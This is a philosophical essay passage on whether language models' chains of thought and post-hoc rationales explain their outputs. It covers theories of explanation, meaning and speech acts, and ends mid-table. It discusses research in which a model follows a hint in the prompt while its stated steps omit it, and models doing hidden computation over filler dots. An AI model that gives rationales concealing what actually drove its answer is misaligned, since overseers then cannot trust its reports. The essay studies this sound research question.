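The answer itself also has to be a *content-giving* proposition, which excludes empty ones such as "Mr. Pheeper died because Mr. Pheeper ceased to live," and it has to follow the *instructions* implicit in the question. Someone whose lights have gone out usually wants an answer that helps get them back on, so Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, would be out of place even though they are true.

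The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the idea of a content-giving proposition is too vague. Achinstein counts answers to "what" and "when" questions as explanations but denies that "186,000 miles per second" explains what the speed of light is, because the number is too large to mean anything to people. The encyclopedia suggests that "seven and a half times round the Earth in one second" might do better. A general rule behind these verdicts is hard to find.

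To meet Achinstein's condition in the hinted question, the model would have to write the three steps with the intention of making the reader understand why it wrote C, by getting her to know that the steps are the correct answer to "Why did the model write C?" Attributing that intention to a program that computes which token is likely to come next assumes a lot.

### Whether an explanation needs an actual act

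People can use the same words to do different things. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose a surgeon makes a mistake, and someone says, "He had been awake for thirty hours." A witness at the hospital's inquiry may say this to explain the mistake. The surgeon's lawyer may say it to excuse him, and the patient's family may say it to criticise him for operating at all. These are three different acts that share one proposition, so it seems that the proposition alone can't be the explanation.

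Achinstein therefore defines an explanation as an ordered pair. Garzón Rodríguez, in *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, a critical commentary in Spanish, gives this example:

(The tides occur because of the moon's gravitational pull; explaining why the tides occur)

The first member is a proposition that answers the question, and the second is a type of act. An excuse might have the same first member but a different second member. Garzón Rodríguez complains that Achinstein gives no example of a different act, but the surgeon's lawyer seems to provide one.

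Garzón Rodríguez notes that Achinstein defines an explanation by a type of act rather than a particular act, so each explanation has a corresponding act of explaining whether or not anyone ever performs it. A type may include many particular acts or none. Similarly, nobody can say what a recipe is without mentioning cooking, but a recipe that nobody has cooked is still a recipe.

So Achinstein can agree with Lewis that there are explanations nobody has given. Step 1 of the argument is that an explanation needs no act of explaining. Achinstein can accept this if it means that nobody need ever have given the explanation, but not if it means that one can say what an explanation is without mentioning explaining. The argument about rationales needs only the first claim.

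Achinstein (1984), in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, still calls his theory pragmatic. Garzón Rodríguez reports that Achinstein calls a sentence *weakly* pragmatic if its truth conditions involve explainers or audiences but its truth doesn't vary with who they are, and *strongly* pragmatic if its truth can vary with them. By this test, "E is an explanation of why the tides occur" is only weakly pragmatic, but Achinstein argues that "E is a *good* explanation of why the tides occur" is strongly pragmatic.

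Garzón Rodríguez objects that the weak kind is pragmatic in name only. If changing the explainer or the audience never changes whether E is an explanation, Hempel could accept the definition and still call explanation non-pragmatic. The objection seems right, at least for deciding whether a rationale can be an explanation.

A defender of Lewis can also say that the thirty hours excuse the surgeon only if tiredness contributed to his mistake. Anyone who accepts the excuse therefore accepts the same causal information that the witness gave, and can learn why the mistake happened from the lawyer as well as from the witness.

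The speaker's act still matters when the words leave their purpose open. *Reasons* (2014), a conference paper on argumentation, discusses the view that the same reasons can serve both as an argument and as an explanation, and suggests that the difference might lie in the acts of arguing and explaining. The three steps about anaemia could be either. If a person had written them, we would ask her which she meant. The section "What a rationale says, and which fact it explains" discusses how to settle this for a model.

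### Putting the audience first

Other philosophers think communication matters more than Lewis allowed, but they emphasize the audience rather than the speaker's intentions. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First*, agrees with Craver that an explanation must depict something really responsible for the explanandum. But many things are responsible for any one event, and she argues that the interests of the people who want an explanation help determine which of them explain it.

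Her example is vampire bats. After a night's hunting, bats that have fed regurgitate blood for others in their group that found none. The question of why bats share food has a different answer from the question of why they regurgitate blood, and an ontic theorist can easily accept this.

Potochnik therefore keeps the question the same: why do the bats share food selectively rather than not at all? Biologists who want to know about natural selection answer that a bat that fails to feed risks starving, and a bat that shares will get blood from others when its own hunting fails. Others, who want to know how the habit spreads through the population, might answer that it spreads by genes, or that young bats learn it from those that raise them. According to Potochnik, neither group would regard the other's answer as an explanation.

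She also claims that an answer combining the two would be worse for either group, because it would wrongly suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how the habit spreads. This is harder to accept, since a biologist who got the combined answer would learn two true things, only one of which she had asked about. Lewis would call that a fault in how the answer was given. The two groups could also be using the same words to ask different questions.

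If Potochnik is right, an explanation needs an audience with interests. She requires only that it at least potentially explain something to someone, and doesn't say that anyone must have intended it for that audience. Like Craver, she recognises a sense in which a graph can explain something, and a rationale might qualify in the same way. A doctor who wonders about the patient and a researcher who wonders whether notes influence the model would then need different things from the rationale.

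### How much an explanation helps a listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make the role of the listener exact. Their listener knows that something happened, has asked why, and is uncertain about the causes. He also has a choice to make, and how well it turns out depends on those causes. They define how good an answer is by how much it helps him:

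goodness = expected reward after hearing the answer − expected reward without it

They calculate both rewards for the actual world, so an answer that pleases but misleads the listener has negative goodness.

In one of their examples, a house near Bob's has caught fire. It had a thatched roof, and it hadn't rained recently. Bob knows both of these facts, but he doesn't know which of them can cause fires, and he considers four possibilities equally likely. His own roof is thatched too. Replacing it is worth 0 to him in every case, while the value of keeping it varies:

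| What the fire depended on | Value to Bob of keeping his roof |
|---|---|
| The thatch alone | −1 |
| The drought alone | +1 |
| Both together | −1 |
| Either one | −1 |

Suppose the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Alice, who knows this, can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because of the drought". Each answer rules out one possibility (that the drought alone caused the fire, or that the thatch alone did), so the two are equally informative. But the first is more useful to Bob, because his decision depends on whether thatch causes fires.

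Harding and colleagues don't calculate the goodness of the two answers, but their formulas make it possible. With no answer, Bob should value keeping his roof at (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. If he always took the better option he would replace it anyway, and the answer about the thatch would be worth nothing to him. Their formulas also allow for a listener who only tends towards the better option. With their "rationality parameter" set to 1 for Bob, he keeps the roof with probability

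eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ),

where v is the value he expects from keeping it. Suppose also that Alice always gives the answer that would help him more if he took it at face value, and that he knows this.

- With no answer, v is −0.5, and he keeps the roof with probability 0.38.
- If she mentions the thatch, v is −1, and the probability falls to 0.27.
- If she mentions the drought, Bob reasons that she would have mentioned the thatch if it had mattered. He concludes that the drought alone caused the fire, so v is +1 and the probability rises to 0.73.

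Bob would in fact lose 1 by keeping the roof, so these probabilities are also his expected losses. The goodness of the answer about the thatch is 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.11, and the goodness of the answer about the drought is 0.38 − 0.73 = −0.35. The drought really was a cause, but Bob would have been better off if Alice had said nothing.

Most of the harm comes from what Alice left out. If Bob took her words at face value, the only possibility he would rule out is the thatch alone, and the goodness of the answer about the drought would be about −0.04. The goodness of the answer about the thatch would still be 0.11. So a listener can benefit from an answer's literal meaning without thinking about the speaker.

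A listener can sometimes learn more by thinking about the speaker. In another of their examples, Charlie is cross with Bob, who arrived late and had also forgotten Charlie's birthday. Alice explains to Bob, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he learns that forgetting the birthday wasn't one, since otherwise Alice would have mentioned it.

A reader of the hinted question can easily make the same kind of inference. The three steps don't mention the note, so she concludes that the note made no difference. This would be reasonable if a knowledgeable and helpful speaker had written the steps, but when a language model wrote them, she first needs evidence that it mentions what affects its answers.

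### Texts that nobody meant as explanations

Suppose a boiler's log contains the line "02:14 shut down: water pressure below minimum." An engineer reads it in the morning and learns why the heating is off. Achinstein can easily identify an explainer here, even though nobody was awake at 02:14 and boilers have no intentions. The boiler's designers chose those words for that fault because they wanted whoever read them to understand it.

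Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?* (2025), similarly notes that a language model's output can carry the communicative aims of the people who build, prompt and deploy it. A teacher who has a model write something for her students may well intend them to understand it. But while the boiler's designers matched each message to a fault, nobody matched the three steps in the hinted question to whatever made the model write C, so the developers' good intentions do little to make the model's rationale an explanation.

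In a purer test case, a program that strings words together at random prints "The heating is off because the water pressure fell," and this happens to be true. In a less extreme case from Leighton, someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a note without intending to communicate anything, and a passer-by treats it as information about the weather. Gaszczyk gives another less extreme case, in which a teacher reads a textbook aloud without understanding the subject. The class can still come to understand it, though he thinks the teacher arguably performs no speech act of explaining or of any other kind.

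Achinstein's best reply is that someone can learn why something happened without anyone explaining it. A doctor can learn from a rash why a child has a fever, though nobody has explained it to her. Unlike the rash, the random sentence expresses a proposition if it has its usual meaning, and that proposition paired with the right type of act is an explanation that somebody could give. An engineer who checks the water pressure and then reads the sentence to the tenants does explain why the heating is off, even though she didn't write the sentence.

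This reply is convincing, but it leaves the act with a fairly small role. The engineer has good reason to believe the log, and none to believe the random sentence, because the sensor makes the log's words depend on the pressure. The designers' intention doesn't make the log reliable, since well-meaning designers can install a faulty sensor. Researchers similarly need a rationale's content to depend on what produced the answer, and they can look for this without first finding out whether the model intended anything.

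### Whether a language model can perform the act

Many who think that speech acts require intentions draw on the philosopher Paul Grice. As Leighton presents Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way (such as by forming a belief), to recognise this intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre to get people out means something by it. If the shout is only a nervous tic, the person means nothing by it, even if people run out.

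Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't have such intentions because they lack a *theory of mind*, the ability to understand others as having beliefs, desires and other mental states.

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind is a causal theory.
3. So language models lack a theory of mind.
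4. Speech acts require intentions of the kind Grice described, and these require a theory of mind.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

Achinstein's condition differs from Grice's, but the argument also applies to it fairly well. A speaker who intends to give an audience knowledge presumably needs some idea of what it is for others to know things.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Tiehen supports it with the views of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on how to infer causes. Correlations alone generally don't show what causes what. But models' training text also contains many reports of experiments and plain statements about causes. Developers also train some models by letting them act and rewarding good results, which is more like experimenting than reading. None of this proves that models understand causes, but an argument that they don't would have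 to address these other sources of information.

Models also do fairly well on tests of theory of mind. Tiehen replies that they do so by a different type of mechanism from the one people use. His evidence is that they don't show a form of behaviour we would expect if they had a theory of mind. This is the right kind of evidence, but it only covers current models, and later ones might behave differently.

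One can also attack premise 4. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without anything like Grice's nested intentions. When an official says "I now pronounce you…", the words get their meaning partly from the official's role. A follower of Grice could reply that toddlers don't yet perform full speech acts, but then it is less clear why researchers should care whether models perform them.

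In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens proposes an account of speech acts that doesn't require an intention. Suppose someone gets a job offer by email and can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. People could stop treating such emails as offers unless they knew a person had written them, but it would then be hard to promise, order or offer anything online. Cousens prefers to accept that models can perform speech acts. He suggests that an utterance is an offer because of what it contributes to the *conversational score*, a notion he takes from Lewis. The score is roughly a running record of what the people in a conversation take for granted and have committed themselves to. This may mean that people can perform speech acts unintentionally too.

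On this view, the three steps might be an act of explaining if readers afterwards treated the question of why the model wrote C as settled. But a false rationale can settle the question for readers as easily as a true one. If explaining requires only this, a researcher learns very little about a model's answer from knowing that the model has explained it.

Gaszczyk relaxes a different requirement, arguing that a speaker can properly explain something without understanding it herself. In his example, Stella is a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because she thinks it her duty. Her students come to understand the theory, although she believes it is false. On this view, a model with no beliefs about its own workings might still explain them properly, but only if it had intentions, since Stella means to teach her students. Gaszczyk also allows a proper explanation to be false, as when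 an expert simplifies a subject for children, so someone who wants to know what produced the letter C needs more than a proper explanation in this sense.

Leighton thinks that nobody needs to decide whether models "really" speak. Grice's conditions belong to one framework among several, and whether to apply them depends on the purpose. To understand how people use a model's output to draw conclusions and coordinate their plans, we can do without them. Models respond to the norms of conversation, for instance by changing an answer when someone corrects it, but they don't take responsibility for what they write. ("What the model's intent and self-knowledge still matter for" discusses responsibility.)

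Leighton and Tiehen therefore disagree less about models than their conclusions suggest. Both deny that current models have Gricean intentions, but Leighton argues that models can take part in linguistic practice without them. If performing Achinstein's act requires such intentions, Leighton has no reason to think that a model performs it.

Even a model with intentions might not have the one needed to explain its output. It could write the three steps to make a doctor understand the patient's anaemia, and it would then have explained the anaemia but not its own answer. To explain its answer, it would have to intend the reader to understand why it wrote C. So even if models can perform speech acts, a given rationale might not be an act of explaining the output.

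### Rationales on each combination of views

The table pairs each view of explanation with each of the two possible answers about speech acts. "Correct" here means correct about what led the model to its output.

| View of explanation | If models can't perform speech acts | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is information or a fact | A correct rationale gives explanatory information about the output. | The same. |
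| Achinstein's theory | The model has explained nothing, but its text may express an explanation that a person could give. | The model has explained its output only if it wrote the rationale with the intention that he describes. |
| The views of Potochnik and of Harding and colleagues | A correct rationale can explain the output to a reader whose interests it serves. She shouldn't assume that whatever it omits made no difference. | The same, but she may draw conclusions from omissions if she has evidence that the model knows what mattered and mentions it. |

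Someone who accepts Achinstein's theory and Tiehen's conclusion can therefore still use rationales. But if a researcher presents a rationale to her colleagues as the reason the model wrote C, she is the one explaining. She is trying to give them knowledge that this is the correct reason, so she needs her own evidence that it is.

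## What a rationale says, and which fact it explains

Step 2 of the argument is that a rationale expresses an explanation of the output, because its sentences state why the model gave that output. The sentences can do this only if they mean something, and some researchers deny that they do, because no speaker meant anything by them. The sentences would also have to be about the model, but the three steps in the hinted question are about iron, inflammation and red blood cells.

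### Words and what speakers mean by them

Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", pointed out that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it and concluded that the text has no meaning. Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that their conclusion doesn't follow, because there are two kinds of meaning.

*Linguistic meaning* is what a community conventionally uses words to say. "Crepuscular" means "active at dawn and dusk", even though most English speakers don't know how to use it. *Speaker meaning* is what a person tries to communicate on a particular occasion. Green's neighbour points to a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She means the wolfhound, but her words refer to a dog of another breed. If a model has no intentions, its text has no speaker meaning but could still have linguistic meaning.

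Someone still has to show that a language model's rationales are words. In an example from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace a line in the shape of a sentence about Nero, but it hasn't used the sentence. Philosophers have given at least three explanations of how a language model differs from the ant without appealing to a speaker's intention to communicate.

### Koch: the model continues an existing use

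Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* starts from Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference, in which someone names a thing and others pick up the name, each from an earlier speaker. A speaker today refers to Aristotle because her use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to the original naming, even if most of what she believes about him is wrong.

Kripke added that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as before. Someone who names her dog after a politician lacks that intention, so she starts a new chain. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but he argues that their design serves the same purpose. People's intentions matter because people are free to start using a name differently, whereas engineers build language models to keep using words as people used them in the training text. On this view, "ferritin" in the rationale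 refers to ferritin because it did so in the medical texts the model learned from.

Green's objection is that models don't use words as people do. They learn from statistics about which words occur together, and they can't look at a red beach ball and describe it. Koch answers that his claim is about what engineers designed the models to do, not how the models do it. He also points out that the causal theory was meant to show that speakers needn't be able to recognise the things they name. Koch seems right on both points.

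Green's better objection is that the theory covers too little. Koch applies it to names and to words for kinds of things, such as "iron". But words like "not", "every" and "must" don't get their meaning by referring to anything, and the same seems true of "because" and "therefore", which a rationale almost always needs.

### Green: the model is sensitive to grammar

Green's alternative applies to every word. He takes the notion of a *phatic act* from J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts. A person performs one by uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not she understands them. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a Swahili noun and "anabweka" a verb can say "Mbwa anabweka", and the words still mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same sentence, grammar would have played no part, and Green says the dust would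 contain no words. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning.

Koch replies that phatic acts require intentions. Austin described them as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, which suggests that the speaker must intend the words to belong to it. If someone coughs and the noise sounds like "go", she hasn't said "go". In an example from John Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German that he doesn't understand. Koch thinks the soldier performs a phatic act only because he intends to produce a German sentence.

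Koch may well be right about Austin, but Green could give up the term and keep the argument. The cough doesn't show that an intention is necessary, because grammar influenced the cough no more than it influenced the dust. Refuting Green would require a case, other than language models, in which the words clearly depend on grammar and still mean nothing.

### Grindrod: the model depends on a language that people maintain

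Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it is a mistake to start by asking whether models have meaningful mental states. Linguistic meaning relies on an existing language, so a speaker can take part in it without supplying the meaning herself. He gives two theories on which this is true.

Gareth Evans distinguished *producers* of a name, who deal directly with the thing named and keep the public information about it up to date, from *consumers*, who only draw on that information. Everyone who now uses the name "Aristotle" is a consumer, and Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a naming practice, which helps settle what the speaker refers to when several things share a name. Grindrod leaves this requirement out and mentions a proposal that later events, such as how the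 conversation continues, could settle the reference instead.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, people keep using a word or a grammatical form because it does something that benefits both speaker and hearer. The function of statements is to give the hearer true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because of its history, even if it misleads the hearer. Words have such a function when it helps to explain why someone or something produced them again. No such function helps to explain the ant's line. Grindrod argues that functions like these do help to explain a model's words, because the model has learned from an enormous record of language use what leads people to use each word. A program that chose each word based only on the word before it would be too crude for its words to have these functions.

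*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys similar views from several other philosophers. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models' texts take their meaning from the human texts behind them. They also note a problem for this view, which is that models seem able to name things they have just made up, such as parts of a picture built from typed characters, even though no earlier text used those names for those things. A model does something similar when it introduces "Case 2" or "the adjusted total" in a rationale.

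These theories differ on why a model's words have meaning, and each has difficulties. But a model's lack of communicative intent clearly isn't enough to show that the sentence "a normal ferritin counts against iron deficiency" is meaningless. Most readers will have assumed the sentence has meaning, since they can check it in a textbook.

### What "I considered" describes

Suppose the model had added, "I considered iron deficiency but ruled it out." This sentence appears to describe how the model reached its answer, which is what step 2 requires.

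"I" usually refers to the speaker, but it isn't obvious what the speaker is here. It could be the neural network, which is a single set of numbers that may be used to answer thousands of people at once, the particular run of the network that produced this text, or the assistant character that the developers trained the network to write as. Grindrod doesn't try to settle how a model's context-dependent words, such as "that", get their reference. Many philosophers appeal to the speaker's intention. Their opponents often appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what is visible, which are of little help with a chatbot. A researcher who wants to know what produced the letter C can still take "I" to stand for whatever produced it, and then find out whether the rest of the sentence is true of it.

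The word "considered" is harder to interpret. In a chain of thought, it might refer to earlier text, such as a paragraph weighing up iron deficiency, which readers can check. But a post-hoc rationale may follow an answer that was only the letter C. In that case there is no earlier text, so "considered" can be true only of the computation that produced the letter.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that an activation pattern must meet to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, and the model must use the information. Researchers can test the first with a probe and the second by altering the activations. One could therefore take "I considered iron deficiency" to mean that, before the model wrote C, its activations carried information about iron deficiency as a possible cause, and that this information affected its choice of letter. People mean more than this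 when they say they considered something, but experiments could at least show the claim to be false when it is read this way.

The theories of meaning above give no reason to think the sentence is true. On Evans's account, doctors who examine patients keep the word "anaemia" connected with anaemia, and the model benefits from what they wrote. But nobody who wrote the training text had observed the computation that produced this letter C. On Millikan's account, the phrase "I considered" survives because people mostly use it when they have considered something, so others can learn from it. A model learns which texts the phrase fits into, and the phrase may fit equally well when the possibility it mentions played no part in the answer.

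### Dots in place of steps

Even if the words in a chain of thought have their usual meaning, they might help the model for a reason unrelated to that meaning. A language model performs more computation for every token in its input and can use the results when it processes later tokens, so adding tokens allows more computation whatever they mean.

Researchers test this with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong reported that language models mostly did no better with them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that small models could learn to use them. The experimenters trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to solve artificial number puzzles with dots in place of the usual reasoning steps. The models solved puzzles that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately.

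The models needed special training to do this. When trained on a mix of dot sequences and sequences whose steps varied with the problem, they learned little from the dots. On problems of length 12 and 14, they did no better with dots than the baseline. At length 10, one model got more than 95% right, but it still got 93.0% right with only a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them. At the time, it was reasonable to think that hidden computation over filler happened only in models trained for it.

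*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) makes this harder to maintain. It tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two general-purpose models with public weights, by putting the filler between the question and the word "Answer" and showing the models five worked examples that also contained filler. In "2-fact addition", where the model presumably has to recall two numbers and add them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. Counting tokens (the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on) helped Kimi K2 more, with 50 of them raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. In a two-step task about letter positions, dots and counting tokens each raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

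Filler placed before the question gave no benefit. This makes sense if the models use the extra tokens to work on the question, because they process text in order and can't start on a question they haven't reached. The experimenters also found a benefit from filler in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when they suppressed its written reasoning.

So general-purpose models can do some useful work while the text contains nothing relevant, and no reader could discover that work from the dots. The gains are modest, though, especially the three-point one. We also can't tell from them how much of the benefit of an ordinary chain of thought comes from its length rather than its content. That would require comparing the chain with the same amount of filler on the same problems. If the filler did equally well, the steps would have helped only through their length.

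### Steps that belong to another problem

Dots have no content that could mislead anyone. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, describes a more worrying case, in which the intermediate text looks like reasoning but is about the wrong problem. The experimenters trained transformers from scratch on problems that a formal solver, a program that follows exact rules, could solve. They compared three kinds of training data:

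- solutions alone
- solutions preceded by the correct steps from the solver
- solutions preceded by steps that had nothing to do with the problem

Models trained on correct steps did much better than those trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the correct solution. Models trained on irrelevant steps performed about as well overall as those trained on correct ones, and better on problems unlike those in their training data.

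In these models, a correct solution was therefore no evidence that the steps before it were right, and irrelevant steps could help as much as relevant ones. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) uses such results to argue that there is little evidence for calling this text "thinking" and that doing so gives people false confidence. The paper is about unedited text that a model produces before its solution, not reasons it gives afterwards. It objects only to the claim that users can interpret this text, and doesn't deny that the text improves the answers.

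We shouldn't conclude that the steps in ordinary chains of thought are also irrelevant to their conclusions. Valmeekam's models learned only from the solver's steps and solutions, and the experimenters had deliberately broken the connection between the two. A chatbot first learns from human writing, where the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion, and it would be surprising if the model never used that connection. The experiments show that training can produce models whose intermediate text helps without being relevant, but they don't show whether it has done so in a given chatbot.

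There is also some reason to expect the connection to weaken, because developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers. This favours any intermediate text that leads to correct answers, whether or not a reader could learn anything from it. On Millikan's theory, this training might even affect what the text means. If the model came to produce a word because it helped with the computation, and no longer because of what it does for readers, the word's old function would no longer explain why it was there, and it would be a mistake to read the text as English. These experiments don't show that this has happened to ordinary chains of thought, which mostly make good sense when read as English.

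### Why the perimeter is 30, and why the model wrote 30

Suppose, then, that the words have their usual meaning. It remains to ask which fact they explain. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides, or legs, are 5 cm and 12 cm long. A typical response first uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the longest side, c, and then adds up the sides:

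c² = 5² + 12² = 25 + 144 = 169

c = √169 = 13

perimeter = 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm

Why 30 is the correct answer is a different question from why the model wrote "30". Only the second question is about the model, since the perimeter of such a triangle would be 30 cm even if computers did not exist. It concerns an event that happened in a particular machine at a particular time.

The calculation fully answers the question of why 30 is correct. It shows where the number comes from and how it would differ for other triangles. With legs of 6 cm and 8 cm, the longest side would be 10 cm and the perimeter 24 cm. The calculation isn't an explanation in Lewis's sense, since his theory is about events and the length of a perimeter has no causal history. Some philosophers might prefer to call it a proof. It would be just as good if a person had written it, or if the model had written it after copying the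 answer from somewhere else.

Whether the calculation also shows why the model wrote 30 depends on how the model got that answer. The triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 is common in textbooks, so the model might have recalled its perimeter, or the prompt might have contained the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt with the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy this line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. Asking why 32 is correct would then make no sense, because it isn't, but one could still ask why the model wrote it.

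| What led the model to its answer | Do the steps show why the answer is correct? | Do they show why the model gave it? |
|---|---|---|
| A computation that corresponds to the steps | Yes | Yes |
| Recalling that this triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm | Yes | No |
| A note in the prompt with the answer 30 | Yes | No |
| A hint in the prompt with the answer 32 | No, since it is wrong | No |

The text could be identical in the first three cases, so checking the calculation can't show which case is the real one.

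This is a serious problem for step 2. The response ends "Therefore, the perimeter of the right triangle is 30 cm." The word "therefore" connects statements about a triangle, and the response never states that the model wrote 30 because of them. Barez and colleagues' version includes remarks such as "I know two sides: 5 cm and 12 cm", but these don't state what produced the answer either. To explain the output, a reader has to add the *bridging claim* that the model wrote 30 because it went through a computation that corresponds to these steps.

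Sometimes the conversation supplies this claim. If someone asks why a car crashed and gets the reply "ice on the road", the reply means that the car crashed because of the ice. If a user asks a model "Why did you answer 30?", the calculation that follows can likewise be read as stating why it did. This reading depends on how questions and answers normally work, so it may not require the model to intend anything. But in the triangle example the user only asked for the perimeter and told the model to think step by step, and in the hinted example both the question and the model's reply were about a patient.

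Step 2, as stated, is therefore false for many chains of thought. Their sentences give reasons why the answer is correct but don't say why the model gave it. A defender of the argument can repair this by letting the researcher add the bridging claim, which she can do without knowing what the model intended. But her claim about the model can be false even if the calculation is flawless.

We could also learn about the model from a rationale that states nothing about it, much as a doctor can learn from a rash why a child has a fever. If models wrote out a calculation only when they had performed a corresponding computation, the written calculation would be a sign of that computation. Only studies of models could establish that they behave this way.

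### Whether an explanation has to trace the mechanism

Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the text a model writes when asked to explain an output doesn't explain that output. Researchers who try to make AI understandable usually want what he calls a *mechanismal explanation*, which faithfully represents some aspect of how the system works, such as its training data or its activations. A model asked for reasons only predicts more text. Sarkar says that if it can't draw on information about how it produced the answer, its reasons can't reflect that process. He calls such texts *exoplanations*, because they remain outside the output they are supposed to explain. He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism.

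Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the network produced it. He suggests that a chatbot should say it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

His case against calling these texts explanations is too strong in one respect. When a model continues a conversation, it can draw on the activations it computed for the earlier tokens, including those from which it produced its answer. It therefore doesn't follow from the fact that an explanation is further text prediction that the information is out of reach. Whether a model uses it to give accurate reasons is something that only experiments can settle. (The section "What the model's intent and self-knowledge still matter for" returns to this.)

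Choi takes the opposite side in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. He argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, not a list of activations. People can't report what their neurons did either, yet nobody concludes that they can't explain themselves. Sarkar partly agrees, since he also notes that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention neurons and usually serve their purpose.

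Choi is right that an explanation needn't trace the mechanism, but he concludes from this too quickly that a justification is enough. Imagine a pupil who copies "30" from her neighbour. When her teacher asks why she wrote it, she works through Pythagoras's theorem without a mistake. Her reasons justify the answer, but the teacher would still say that they weren't why she wrote it, and he wouldn't need to know anything about her neurons to say so. The correct explanation, "I copied it", is in ordinary language.

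The same is true of the hinted question. "The model wrote C because the note gave C as the answer" mentions no activations, but it is about the model and might be true. Philosophers call the reasons that made the difference *operative reasons*, and even a perfect justification may include none of them.

### How much credit the evidence supports

People judge rationales more easily by how good the reasoning is than by what produced the answer, so it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about the other. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, warns against a similar mistake in psychology. Wang is writing about the use of language models to explain *human* decisions, such as why people turn down a risky bet, and distinguishes three achievements:

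- *Decision prediction*: the model correctly predicts what people choose. The evidence is its accuracy on choices it hasn't seen.
- *Rationale generation*: the model gives a coherent and plausible account of a choice. The evidence is what readers or experts think of the account.
- *Decision explanation*: the account correctly identifies something that produced or shaped the choice. This needs evidence that connects the account with a definite cause and rules out weaker possibilities.

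A system could succeed at the first two and fail at the third, for example by predicting choices from statistical patterns and then attaching a made-up explanation to each prediction. Wang therefore wants researchers to ask whether a system that was given the choice but not its causes could have passed the same test.

In Wang's cases, a text may describe the language model's computation perfectly and still be wrong about the person. Explaining a model's own output is different, because there the researcher wants a correct description of its computation. But the storyteller test still applies well. If we gave a second language model the question about the anaemic patient, told it that the answer was C, and asked for reasons, it would very likely produce much the same three steps without any information about what happened in the first model. So the quality of those steps can't be evidence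 that they describe the first model's computation.

Wang also asks researchers to specify what an account should get right before they test it, because a vague account can seem to fit whatever they find. For the hinted question, "the model reasoned about the patient" is too vague, while "the model chose C partly because the ferritin was normal" is specific enough to be wrong. A second model that knew only the answer could not tell whether that claim was true.

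## Whether the stated steps caused the answer

The bridging claim is that the model gave its answer because of a computation that corresponds to the stated steps. This is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. Most of the tests rely on an idea from Woodward's theory that something is a cause of an outcome if intervening on it would change the outcome.

An intervention changes something from outside, in a way that could affect the outcome only through that thing. Interventions therefore show the direction of causation. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading isn't a cause of the storm. Sawing two metres off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end doesn't shorten the pole.

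Language models are unusually easy to experiment on in this way. Nobody can rerun a car crash without the ice, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same question without the note, replace a step in its chain of thought, or overwrite some of its activations, and can repeat these experiments thousands of times.

### Being a cause and reporting the causes

A post-hoc rationale is written after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer, though it can correctly describe what did. A chain of thought may be a cause of the answer without correctly describing the answer's causes.

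The hinted question shows how the two can come apart. It has three variables: whether the note is present, which rationale the model writes, and which answer it gives. The note can affect the answer directly, or it can affect the rationale, which then affects the answer:

note → answer

note → rationale → answer

Suppose for simplicity that with the note, the model always writes the three steps in favour of C. Without the note, it always writes other steps, which include the fact that inflammation can raise ferritin and end with the conclusion that the patient lacks iron (B). A researcher can put either set of steps into the input, with or without the note, and measure the probability of C. Here are invented results for two models.

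| Note | Steps in the input | Probability of C if the model uses its steps | Probability of C if the model ignores its steps |
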